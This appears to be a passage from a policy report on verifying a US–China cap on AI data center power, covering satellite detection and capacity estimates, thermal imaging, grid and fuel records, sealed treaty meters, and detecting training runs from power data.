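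Indexing the cap to a reference chip named in the treaty avoids guessing how fast chips will improve. Whenever a more efficient chip replaced the reference chip, the cap would shrink in proportion. The size of the cut would depend on which efficiency figure the parties accepted. An index based on Nvidia's claim of a 5.4-fold efficiency gain for Rubin would cut the cap by 81%. One based on rated 4-bit training speed would cut it by about 61%, if Rubin used the same power per chip. Either cut would take effect while almost every installed chip was still an older model.

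The treaty could delay each cut by two or three years, or use an average of the chips sold. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar this way, giving more weight to widely sold chips. A similar index for performance per watt would reflect the chips in use more closely, but it would need sales records from both countries. Indexing would also give manufacturers a reason to understate efficiency or stop publishing it, since a better figure would shrink their customers' allowance, and a military program could keep its best chip secret.

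The parties could instead meet every few years to set a new cap, which would let them adjust for surprises. Between meetings, the cap would still loosen. Over three years, it would loosen by a factor of 2.7 if chip efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, and by 4.1 if it improved 1.6-fold. Each state could also block a change. If the old cap stays in force when talks fail, the state whose chips are improving faster gains by refusing to agree. If the cap falls automatically unless both agree otherwise, the slower state has less to lose from a deadlock, in relative terms, only if its compute shrinks no faster than its rival's.

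A schedule of moderate cuts, perhaps 25% a year, with a review every year or two, looks more workable than any of these methods alone. The cap would keep tightening even if talks broke down, and the parties could correct a wrong guess before the error had compounded for five years.

Better algorithms would loosen even a cap perfectly adjusted for chip efficiency, as they loosen every limit on hardware or operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Combined with a 40% annual gain in performance per watt, that makes each megawatt 4.2 times as useful every year. To offset both, the parties would have to cut the cap by 76% a year.

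## What satellites can show about a data center's power

Every cap considered so far, fixed or shrinking, requires each state to find out how many megawatts the other's data centers use. A state can do part of this with satellites, which don't need the other side's cooperation. Diplomats call such tools national technical means. The observer has to find a site, estimate its power capacity, and measure the power it is drawing. Satellites are good at finding large sites, but they give only a rough estimate of capacity and, so far, very little information about draw.

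### Finding a site

A rack of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses over 100 kW, roughly ten times as much power as a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that air alone cannot remove the resulting heat fast enough. Operators therefore pump liquid past the chips and release the heat through large outdoor equipment that is visible from above.

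Epoch AI looks in satellite photographs for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The features vary by country. In China, a building often covers the substation, so an analyst sees only the cables coming out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images with pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller for recognizing this equipment. Epoch AI uses pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on each unit. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are small enough to show cleared land or a new roof.

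Most searches start from a tip. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency would also have better images and other sources.

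The 10 MW detection limit is based on a 2025 program by Joshua Clymer, described by Koopmanschap and Barten, that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many factories and hospitals inspectors would visit by mistake.

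Cooling equipment and building size give physical reasons to expect a limit of about this size. Evaporative cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey that found cooling towers at 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters but only 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

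Because the limit is in megawatts, a state with more efficient chips can hide more compute below it. A site with 10 MW of IT load could hold about 12,500 H100-equivalents if it used GB200s, but only 5,400 if it used Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take a little over two days with the GB200s and between five and six days with the 910Cs.

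These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state making an effort could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. One way is to use a design like Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. An operator could also avoid cooling towers by discharging hot water into a river, though American law regulates this because it can harm wildlife.

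### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Once an analyst has found a site, the cooling equipment gives an estimate of its power capacity, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building has to leave it as heat. Epoch AI's method has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment. Large fans on big rectangular blocks usually mean evaporative cooling towers, and grids of many small fans mean air-cooled chillers.
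2. Count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area.
3. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit, using a statistical relationship between these measurements and the rated capacities of hundreds of commercial products.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. The division is necessary because the cooling plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.
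5. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.

If a site has 100 MW of cooling capacity and the cooling overhead is 1.1 (an invented value), its IT power is 91 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2, its facility power is 109 MW.

Google's campus in Omaha provides a test of the third step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch AI's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry convention is to count every three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. By that convention, the flow equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's result.

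Despite this agreement, the building may use far less than 210 MW. Epoch AI's directory lists only 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building. Epoch AI says cooling capacity lies between peak IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the towers would imply an IT load of 175 to 210 MW, more than twice the listed figure. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days. The conversion from gallons to watts also assumes the water cools by 5.6°C in the tower. If it cools by half as much, the same flow carries half the heat. The permit confirms the size of the towers, but inspectors would need other evidence to learn how much heat the building produces.

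Two other Google sites have the same estimate of 79 MW per building. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)* each list three buildings with seven towers per building and a total of 237 MW. If 79 MW is wrong for this design, it is wrong for all nine buildings at the three sites, and the errors will add up instead of canceling.

A mistake in the first step can be much worse. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative towers, and its model estimated the power at 1.5 GW. Epoch AI considered this unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Lockwood, whose website collects technical details of large computing systems, says over 90% of the facility is served by dry coolers, which evaporate no water. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft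 announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) across.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, based on company statements, permits and images. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 440 MW for the facility, so the original result was more than three times too high. If the 172 fans serve the whole 369 MW, each removes the heat from about 2 MW of equipment. The fans on the Omaha towers look similar from above, each a large circle on a box, but in Epoch AI's model a slightly smaller one accounts for 15 MW, because evaporating water carries away far more heat than blowing air over a coil.

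The estimates for Fairwater kept changing after Epoch AI found the error. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for a campus of four buildings, or about 825 MW each, and called the figure more speculative than its others. The July 2026 entry lists eleven buildings totaling 2.26 GW of IT power by May 2028. Microsoft redesigned part of the campus in the meantime, which explains some of the change, but the estimate for each of the early buildings also fell by almost half.

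Estimates are more reliable when several kinds of evidence agree. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, where each row of chillers is clearly visible, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, including the cooling equipment, the substations and the gas turbines. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the range was much wider. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. (The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database.)

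### How large the errors are

Product specifications alone give only a rough estimate of a cooling unit's capacity. Epoch AI found that the real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on operating conditions. For example, a chiller removes more heat when the outside air is cool, so the same machine can have several rated capacities.

In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. Its estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where it had the true cooling capacity, and in other cases they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this range is probably too optimistic for new sites. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true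 value would then be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. The errors could be larger in China, because most of Epoch AI's experience is with American sites, where permits and company statements help.

An error of a factor of 1.4 would be acceptable in market research, but it makes a satellite estimate poor evidence for accusing a rival government. Suppose a treaty limits a site to 100 MW of IT load and the satellite estimate is 140 MW. If errors in both directions are equally likely, there is about one chance in ten that the site complies. A government that wanted to be 95% sure of a violation would need an estimate of about 154 MW, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A state that knew this could exceed its limit by a third with little risk of being caught by satellites alone.

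Comparing images of the same site over time avoids much of this error. If a treaty required Google to cut capacity by 25% at a building with seven cooling towers, an analyst could see whether two towers had been taken down without knowing exactly how much heat each one removed. The method works only if the operator has to dismantle equipment, and spare towers would weaken it.

Images taken over time can also help check declarations about new sites. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW site at Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the steelwork was at best nearing completion in August. Images from the steelwork stage can also show where the rows of racks will stand, before the roof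 blocks the view.

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build, which gives the other side plenty of time to notice. Some go up much faster; xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days. Monthly satellite photographs of every known site would still show such a project under construction several times before it opened, unless the builders had moved into an existing factory and done most of the work indoors.

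### Reading power draw from photographs

Photographs give some clues to how much power a data center is drawing, which is hard to tell from its estimated capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapor rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two Google buildings in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and concluded that both were running close to full capacity. At Papillion, Epoch AI used vapor to judge when two of the buildings started operating.

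Vapor is a weak measure of load. A tower that produces a visible cloud in cold, damp air may produce none on a warm, dry day while removing just as much heat. At Council Bluffs, the operator could have been running five towers at high load, or seven at lower load with the cloud above two of them too thin to see. Even if the conclusion was right, it applies only to one moment in January.

Moving fans are another clue that a data center is operating. Satellites record the colors of an image at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored traces. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these traces on many cooling fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. For another site, Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* relied on drone footage of spinning fans. Neither method gives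 the fans' speed, which the Federation of American Scientists says analysts cannot determine from satellite images. A fan at half speed moves about half as much air as one at full speed, so seeing a fan turn is not enough to determine the data center's load.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following a data center's construction than for monitoring its operations. An inspector who estimates 100 MW of capacity from the rooftop and sees the fans turning can conclude only that the data center is drawing some power, probably no more than 100 MW.

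### What a thermal sensor records

Thermal infrared sensors seem better suited to measuring a data center's heat. Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and more of it as the surface gets warmer. A sensor in orbit measures this radiation, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers, which clear air lets through. Software converts the reading into a temperature.

Thermal satellites vary widely in the detail they capture. According to *HeatMat* (2026), which describes a simulator of heat in cities, the American Landsat satellite measures surface temperatures at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days. A 10 MW data center could fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, which would fill only a fifth of one pixel, so its warmth blends with that of the parking lot and fields around it. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, offers 3.5-meter pixels, which are about 800 times smaller in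 area. A fan 5.5 meters across covers about two of them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, and expects useful detail of buildings and equipment at that resolution.

Even a perfectly sharp temperature map would not give a data center's heat output, because most of the heat leaves in moving air and water vapor, and very little leaves as radiation from surfaces. Near room temperature, a surface radiates about 6 watts more per square meter for each degree it warms. If the machines in a 100 MW data center warm its 20,000-square-meter roof by 5°C, the roof radiates about 0.6 MW more, or 0.6% of the total. Bright midday sun delivers about 20 MW to the same roof. A pale roof that reflects 70% of that sunlight still absorbs 6 MW, ten times the extra radiation from the machines' heat. Night images avoid the sun,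 but roofs and pavement keep some of the day's heat for hours.

A thermal image of the cooling equipment is more useful than one of the roof, but estimating power from it also requires knowing the airflow. The heat that fans remove depends on how much air they move and how much that air warms. A group of dry coolers that warms 1,000 kilograms of air a second by 10°C removes about 10 MW. If the fans move twice as much air, the same 10 MW warms it by only 5°C. A thermal image can at best show the temperature, so without the fan speed an analyst cannot tell whether a 5°C rise means 10 MW or 5 MW. Wind adds to the uncertainty by cooling the outer surfaces.

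Evaporation makes heat even harder to detect in thermal images. In a cooling tower, most of the heat goes into evaporating water rather than raising the temperature. A tower that removes 30 MW can look only slightly warmer than its surroundings, or on a hot day cooler than a nearby sunlit roof. Two data centers that draw the same power can look very different in thermal images if one uses evaporative towers and the other uses dry coolers.

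The temperature reading itself can be several degrees wrong. Materials differ in how well they radiate heat, so a bare metal duct appears colder than a painted one at the same temperature. Moisture in the air also absorbs part of the signal. *HeatMat* compared its simulation of a district of Detroit with a Landsat image taken at midday on July 27, 2024. The two agreed on which areas were hotter but differed in absolute temperature. The paper attributes the difference to the Landsat image, which was not corrected for the atmosphere or for differences between materials. Thermal images are therefore more reliable for comparing parts of one scene than for measuring the temperature of any part.

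### What thermal images have achieved

Thermal cameras can measure power quite well in the laboratory. Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues (2023), in *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging*, estimated how much power individual components on a circuit board used. With cheap infrared cameras, they achieved a mean error of 10% for components that used more than 0.3 watts. Their method requires someone to mark where each component is, from the board's layout or by hand. A satellite analyst can outline a data center's cooling units in a similar way, but has to view them through the atmosphere and cannot control the fans or the weather. The 10% error was measured on small electronics at close range, so it is weak evidence of how accurately a satellite could measure the power of a 100 MW building.

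SatVu (2025) makes much larger claims for its satellites. In December 2025 it published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said that heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were active. A month later, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) told investors that such images could reveal when a data center begins operating, often days or weeks before a public announcement. The company has a product to sell, and neither text gives a figure in megawatts or an error rate. SatVu also promises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to believe, because clouds block thermal infrared and a satellite in low orbit passes over any one site only briefly.

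The narrower claim that thermal images can tell active equipment from idle is plausible. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, another vendor's account, describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center unit that had supposedly started up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the data center unit was not yet running. But a drone flies much closer than a satellite and needs access to the airspace, which a rival state can refuse.

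Knowing whether a building is on or off would still help verify a treaty. If a state declared that it had shut down a hall, a warm chiller on the roof would be good reason to ask for an inspection. However, nothing SatVu or SynMax has published shows that a thermal image could distinguish a hall running at 30% of its capacity from one running at 90%.

### The heat island dispute

A widely reported study of data centers and surface temperature shows how easy it is to read too much into thermal data. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, describes the study, a preprint by a team led from the University of Cambridge that used NASA temperature data for 2004 to 2024. It found that the land surface around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by about 2°C on average and by as much as 9°C in some places, with effects up to 10 kilometers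 away. Critics replied that much of the warming comes from replacing fields and vegetation with buildings, whatever those buildings contain. No journal had reviewed the study when Rogelberg wrote.

The critics' explanation fits the physics better, especially at longer distances. If the heat from a 100 MW data center spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers, it would add about 0.3 watts per square meter, compared with as much as 1,000 from the midday sun. Most of the sites must also be far smaller than 100 MW, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. An inspector who compared surface temperatures before and after construction would mostly measure the effect of asphalt and roofing. To isolate the heat from the machines, the inspector would have to compare the same finished buildings with the machines on and off.

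### Measurement error compared with the efficiency gap

For a treaty meant to limit compute, errors in the power estimate combine with uncertainty about the chips. Suppose a satellite analyst estimates that a Chinese site has 100 MW of IT load. That estimate may be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, and the racks could hold either Ascend 910Cs or GB200s, which differ by a factor of 2.3 in rated compute per watt.

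| What the observer knows | IT load | Rated compute (H100-equivalents) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are 910Cs, power is uncertain | 71–140 MW | 39,000–76,000 | 2.0 |
| Power is exactly 100 MW, chips are unknown | 100 MW | 54,000–126,000 | 2.3 |
| Neither the power nor the chips | 71–140 MW | 39,000–176,000 | 4.5 |

The two sources of uncertainty are about equally large, so even a perfect satellite measurement of power would only narrow the range from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold. In one case in five, the power estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the 4.5-fold range is too narrow.

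Satellites could still support a treaty that gave China a larger power allowance to make up for less efficient chips. If the United States could use 100 MW at a site and China 230 MW, an analyst could usually tell which limit a site was built for, because the difference is well outside the normal error. But negotiators would also argue over differences too small to check by satellite. Published estimates of the efficiency ratio run from 2.3 to 2.6, a difference of 13%, and cooling assumptions change the IT load under a facility cap by 17%. Even a year of progress in chip efficiency, at 30% to 40%, is no larger than the usual error in one estimate of a site's power.

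Revisions to Epoch AI's database on November 6, 2026, show that estimating a site's power and estimating its compute are separate problems. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the power estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger fell by 8%, from 184 to 170 MW. At Wuhu, another Huawei site, the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had assumed that Wuhu held only Ascend 910Cs, but now thinks it holds a mixture of three Huawei models and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s.

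## Grid records, meters and power made on site

An electricity meter directly measures how much power a data center is drawing, which is very hard to determine by satellite. But the meter usually belongs to a utility or to the data center's owner, so a rival government learns the reading only if somebody publishes it, hands it over or leaks it.

### What each record measures

| Record | What it measures | Who holds it | Main weakness |
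|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bill | Monthly energy and highest draw | Utility and customer | Misses power made on site |
| Grid operator's load data | Power delivered, often hour by hour | Grid operator | Public figures usually cover whole regions |
| Interconnection file | The connection a developer asks for | Utility or grid operator | Records plans, not use |
| Substation and line ratings | The most power the equipment can carry | Utility or site owner | Includes spare equipment |
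| Fuel deliveries | Energy in the gas, diesel or coal that arrives | Fuel supplier and customer | Depends on generator efficiency |
| Treaty meter | Power or energy at an agreed point | Both states | Covers declared sites only |

A large customer's bill covers both power draw and energy use. For the 100 MW site in the earlier example, the bill would show a peak near 100 MW and about 51,100 MWh for the month. Running at the peak for all 730 hours would take 73,000 MWh, so the site's load factor, its actual energy use divided by that maximum, is 70%. A factory that draws power only during one eight-hour weekday shift has a load factor of about 24%.

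Interconnection files and equipment ratings are evidence of capacity, but both tend to overstate it. Developers ask for far more power than they use. Cryptocurrency mines had asked to connect 41 GW in Texas alone, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). The state's grid operator had approved planning studies for only 9 GW of that.

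The most power a large transmission line can carry is its voltage times its rated current times √3, because it has three live conductors. A 138,000-volt line rated at 900 amperes can deliver about 215 MW. The data center it supplies may use half of that, since utilities build in spare capacity. Huawei's Horinger campus, for instance, has a 304 MW substation for about 170 MW of IT load.

Regional load data is too coarse to reveal one site. A 100 MW data center is 0.02% of average American demand, which the EIA puts at about 450,000 MW. A grid operator can do better by comparing the electricity that enters a region with the amount billed to customers there. But some electricity is always lost as heat in the wires, and nobody knows exactly how much. In a region that uses 10,000 MW, an error of half a percentage point in estimated losses is 50 MW, as much as a fairly large data center uses. Inspectors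 looking for an undeclared site therefore need the records of individual customers.

### Loads that look like data centers

AI training produces a high and steady load. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI causes, a training run keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days or months. In hourly data, this load resembles that of a large industrial plant. The load from running finished models is less regular because it depends on when users send requests and how much work each request needs.

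Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, so a steady load day and night is a useful first filter. Koopmanschap and Barten list other sites that pass it. At 10 MW, these include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital and university campuses. At 1 MW, they also include hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, the load fits among those of millions of ordinary American customers.

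Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest case because they too are buildings full of computers and cooling equipment. The EIA identified 137 mines in the United States and could estimate the maximum power of 101, a total of 10,275 MW, or about five times a 2 GW cap. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52. The agency found the mines mainly through trade publications, company reports, news articles and letters to Congress. It said mines are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers, and they move when they find cheaper power.

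The EIA's estimate of the mines' total electricity use was also very uncertain. Using a global index of bitcoin mining, it estimated that American mines used 25 to 91 TWh in 2023, a 3.6-fold range. The site-by-site count gave about 70 TWh, assuming the mines ran at 80% of capacity. The EIA is a government agency and was studying a legal business in its own country, so inspectors looking for undeclared AI sites in a rival's territory would probably do worse unless they had better access.

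The size of an electrical load is weak evidence of what the power is used for. At a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, the operators of two cryptocurrency mines have told the state that each mine may need up to 500 MW. A smelter, a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center could all justify a connection of that size, and all three would use it around the clock.

A site's operating pattern and physical output can also help narrow down what it uses electricity for. Cryptocurrency mines often shut down when electricity is expensive. The EIA describes a Texas program in which large users, many of them mines, agreed to cut up to 1,530 MW at times of peak demand. An aluminum smelter can't stop for long because the metal in its cells would freeze, but inspectors can weigh its output. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 MWh, so a plant that draws 100 MW all year should produce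 about 63,000 tonnes. If it ships only 20,000 tonnes, most of the electricity went to something else.

None of this evidence is enough to show that a site is running AI. A training run can also pause when power is expensive, and a site that makes a real product can also house a computer hall. Scher and colleagues leave the identification to inspectors, who would be looking into all sites with especially high or unexplained power consumption by about the tenth day of the agreement.

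Even combined, the methods could miss some sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have an IT load of 8 to 80 MW with GB200 systems and 18 to 184 MW with Ascend 910Cs. Electricity records are still worth having because they fail for different reasons than satellite images do, and may show unusually high power use at a building that looks ordinary from above.

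### Power made on site

A grid meter does not record the electricity a data center generates on site. The best-known case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It draws 150 MW from the grid, according to *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, a post by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require energy reporting. Before the full grid connection was ready, xAI generated the rest of its power with gas turbines, 20 of them without permits.

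ARI says the company ran those turbines "at double their permitted capacity". The turbines had no permit, so this probably means that the whole site had about twice the generation its permit covered. The extra turbines were discovered through flights that civil society groups paid for, rather than through electricity records. A separate satellite analysis found that peak pollution nearby had risen by 79%.

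The pollution reading is suggestive, but it can't be converted into megawatts, because traffic and other plants emit some of the same gases and the amount per megawatt-hour depends on the turbine and its filters. An air permit is more useful because it normally lists the number and size of the machines. But the agency that issues it knows only what the owner has applied for, which was the problem in Memphis.

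An inspector can estimate how much electricity a site makes more precisely from its gas supply than from satellite images. A simple gas turbine turns about 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity. To supply 100 MW, it burns gas at a rate of 286 MW, or roughly 650,000 cubic meters a day, which a pipeline company meters for billing. If the inspector knows the gas flow, but only that the efficiency is between 30% and 40%, the electrical output is between 86 and 114 MW. A typical satellite estimate would be 71 to 140 MW. To get the site's total power, the inspector would have to add whatever it takes from the grid.

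Other fuels need deliveries too. Diesel generators supplying 100 MW would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or close to 20 tanker trucks. In much of China the fuel would more likely be coal, which arrives by train and is stored in piles that satellites can photograph.

A data center that generates its electricity on site from gas also gives off almost three times as much heat as one that buys the same electricity from the grid. Of the 286 MW in the gas, 186 MW leaves the turbines as heat, and the other 100 MW becomes heat after passing through the chips. Much of the extra heat leaves as exhaust at around 500°C, so turbine stacks are far easier to see in a thermal image than cooling towers, where the water is only lukewarm.

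Some data centers could also take electricity directly from a neighboring power station. American cryptocurrency mines already do this, and the EIA could see it in the monthly and yearly reports that power plants file. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021, and the plants used a growing share of their output on site. But the agency knew which plants to examine because press articles and company reports had already linked them to mining.

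Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make off-grid generation routine. A treaty that relied on grid meters would then leave more power uncounted each year, even if no one broke the rules.

### Access in the United States and China

The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, most of them small, and several regional grid operators. Foreign analysts can learn a good deal from company filings, local permits and the reports that power plants send to the EIA, but much less about how much power a particular data center uses. There is no standard federal or state requirement to report this, according to ARI, and utilities see a site's total load but not how it is split between computing and cooling.

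Even the total electricity use of the largest customers is often private. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that contracts with local utilities often conceal how much electricity large crypto mines use. It adds that federal law lets the EIA demand figures from any company engaged in "major energy consumption".

In 2024 the EIA tried to use this authority to survey cryptocurrency mines. It obtained emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey, planned to run it from February to July, and then discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as something the federal government could do. Under a power cap, the US government would have to declare figures for AI data centers that it does not now routinely collect.

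State-owned companies deliver nearly all of China's electricity. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid serve most of the country, and a company owned by the regional government serves western Inner Mongolia, where Huawei's Horinger campus is. Beijing could therefore collect the meter records of every large data center with a few orders. But the published figures mostly cover sectors and regions, so a foreign analyst studying one site has to rely on satellite images and occasional local announcements.

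American grid records are scattered across many companies and regulators, which makes them hard to collect but also hard to falsify consistently. Chinese records are easier to collect, but the government under inspection owns the companies that keep them. Readings from a state grid company would therefore be a declaration by the Chinese state, useful mainly for comparison with other evidence. American negotiators could reasonably ask for more, but Chinese negotiators could answer that a determined American government could also get a private utility to cooperate with a secret project.

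If both sides agreed to exchange only the records their laws already make public, China would learn more than the United States would. A treaty would need to require the same records from both, starting with the monthly energy use and peak power draw of every customer above an agreed size.

### Sealed meters read by both sides

Each state could install its own meters at the other's declared sites instead of trusting the other's records. Baker and colleagues consider power meters and other external sensors a promising way to monitor existing chips, because inspectors can add them without replacing the hardware. They also list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems. But their method of accounting for compute requires more than a power cap does. For a cap, a meter only has to record megawatts at the edge of a site. Such meters are ordinary technology,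 and most of the difficulty lies in the rules for using them.

The meters have to cover every route by which electricity enters or leaves. For any period, the site's consumption is:

**energy used = grid imports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports**

Suppose a site imports 1,800 MWh from the grid in one day and generates 600 MWh on site. Its battery takes in 100 MWh and gives back 85 MWh. The site has used 2,385 MWh, an average of 99 MW, while the grid meter alone shows an average of 75 MW. The parties would have to decide whether the 15 MWh lost in the battery counts against the cap.

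Each metering point needs protection against tampering. Meters for large loads read a small current from a transformer clamped around the cable, rather than the full current, so seals have to cover the transformer and wiring as well as the meter's case. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras for similar purposes. The meter could also digitally sign each reading, so that inspectors could detect any change made in transit.

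Neither government will want a sealed meter built by its rival inside its most important data centers. One solution is for each side to supply several identical meters and let the host pick some at random to take apart and others to install. Two meters on each cable, one from each state, would expose a fault or fraud in either meter.

Meter calibration matters because small errors add up if they all go in the same direction. Random 2% errors across a hundred sites mostly cancel out, but if every meter in a country reads 2% low, a state at a 2 GW cap can draw an extra 40 MW, enough to run GB200 systems equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Inspectors would need a portable reference meter that both sides trust and the right to connect it at short notice.

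An operator should not benefit when a meter fails. The treaty could charge the site for its full capacity until the meter works again. Over a ten-hour gap, a 100 MW site that averages 70 MW would be charged 300 MWh more than it normally uses, which gives the operator a reason to repair the meter quickly.

Backup generators need meters too, even if they run for only a few hours a year. A data center that loses or leaves the grid normally continues on batteries and backup generators, so its grid meter reads zero while the chips keep working. ARI mentions a case in 2024 when 60 data centers in Virginia suddenly went offline.

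### Telling training from other work

A treaty might restrict training but let companies keep serving customers with existing models. Inspectors would then need to know what the electricity was used for. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be hard to determine from power readings if the operator was a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues also found high-level measurements too coarse for this purpose. Two newer studies, each with an author from the Baker team, reach more hopeful conclusions.

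Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished between training a model, running a finished one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable because it periodically updates the model's parameters, a step that is limited mostly by memory access and draws power differently. This is good evidence for one chip, but applying the method to a data center would require probes on the hardware itself and probably inspectors on site all the time.

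In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect large training runs from a meter for the whole facility. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. Their power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange, so the site's total draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. The method can follow this pattern even when its timing drifts. When the runs were not disguised, it detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases with no large run.

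At that rate, a meter at a site with no large training run would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many periods. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the combined test gave three false alarms.

These results all come from simulation, because measurements from whole data centers are proprietary. The simulated site also gave 90% of its AI power to one job, and a site running many medium-sized jobs could be harder to interpret. The method detects a regular pattern in power use, so other repetitive work could be mistaken for training, including large batches of questions to a finished model. An operator could sometimes disguise training, though usually by wasting computation. The result justifies testing the method at a real site but is not yet strong enough to support an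 accusation.

The method also needs a much faster meter than a power cap does, one that takes at least two readings a second. When Kimpson and colleagues averaged each reading over a full second, detection fell to 32%. A monthly bill, or even a five-minute average, does not show the beat at all.

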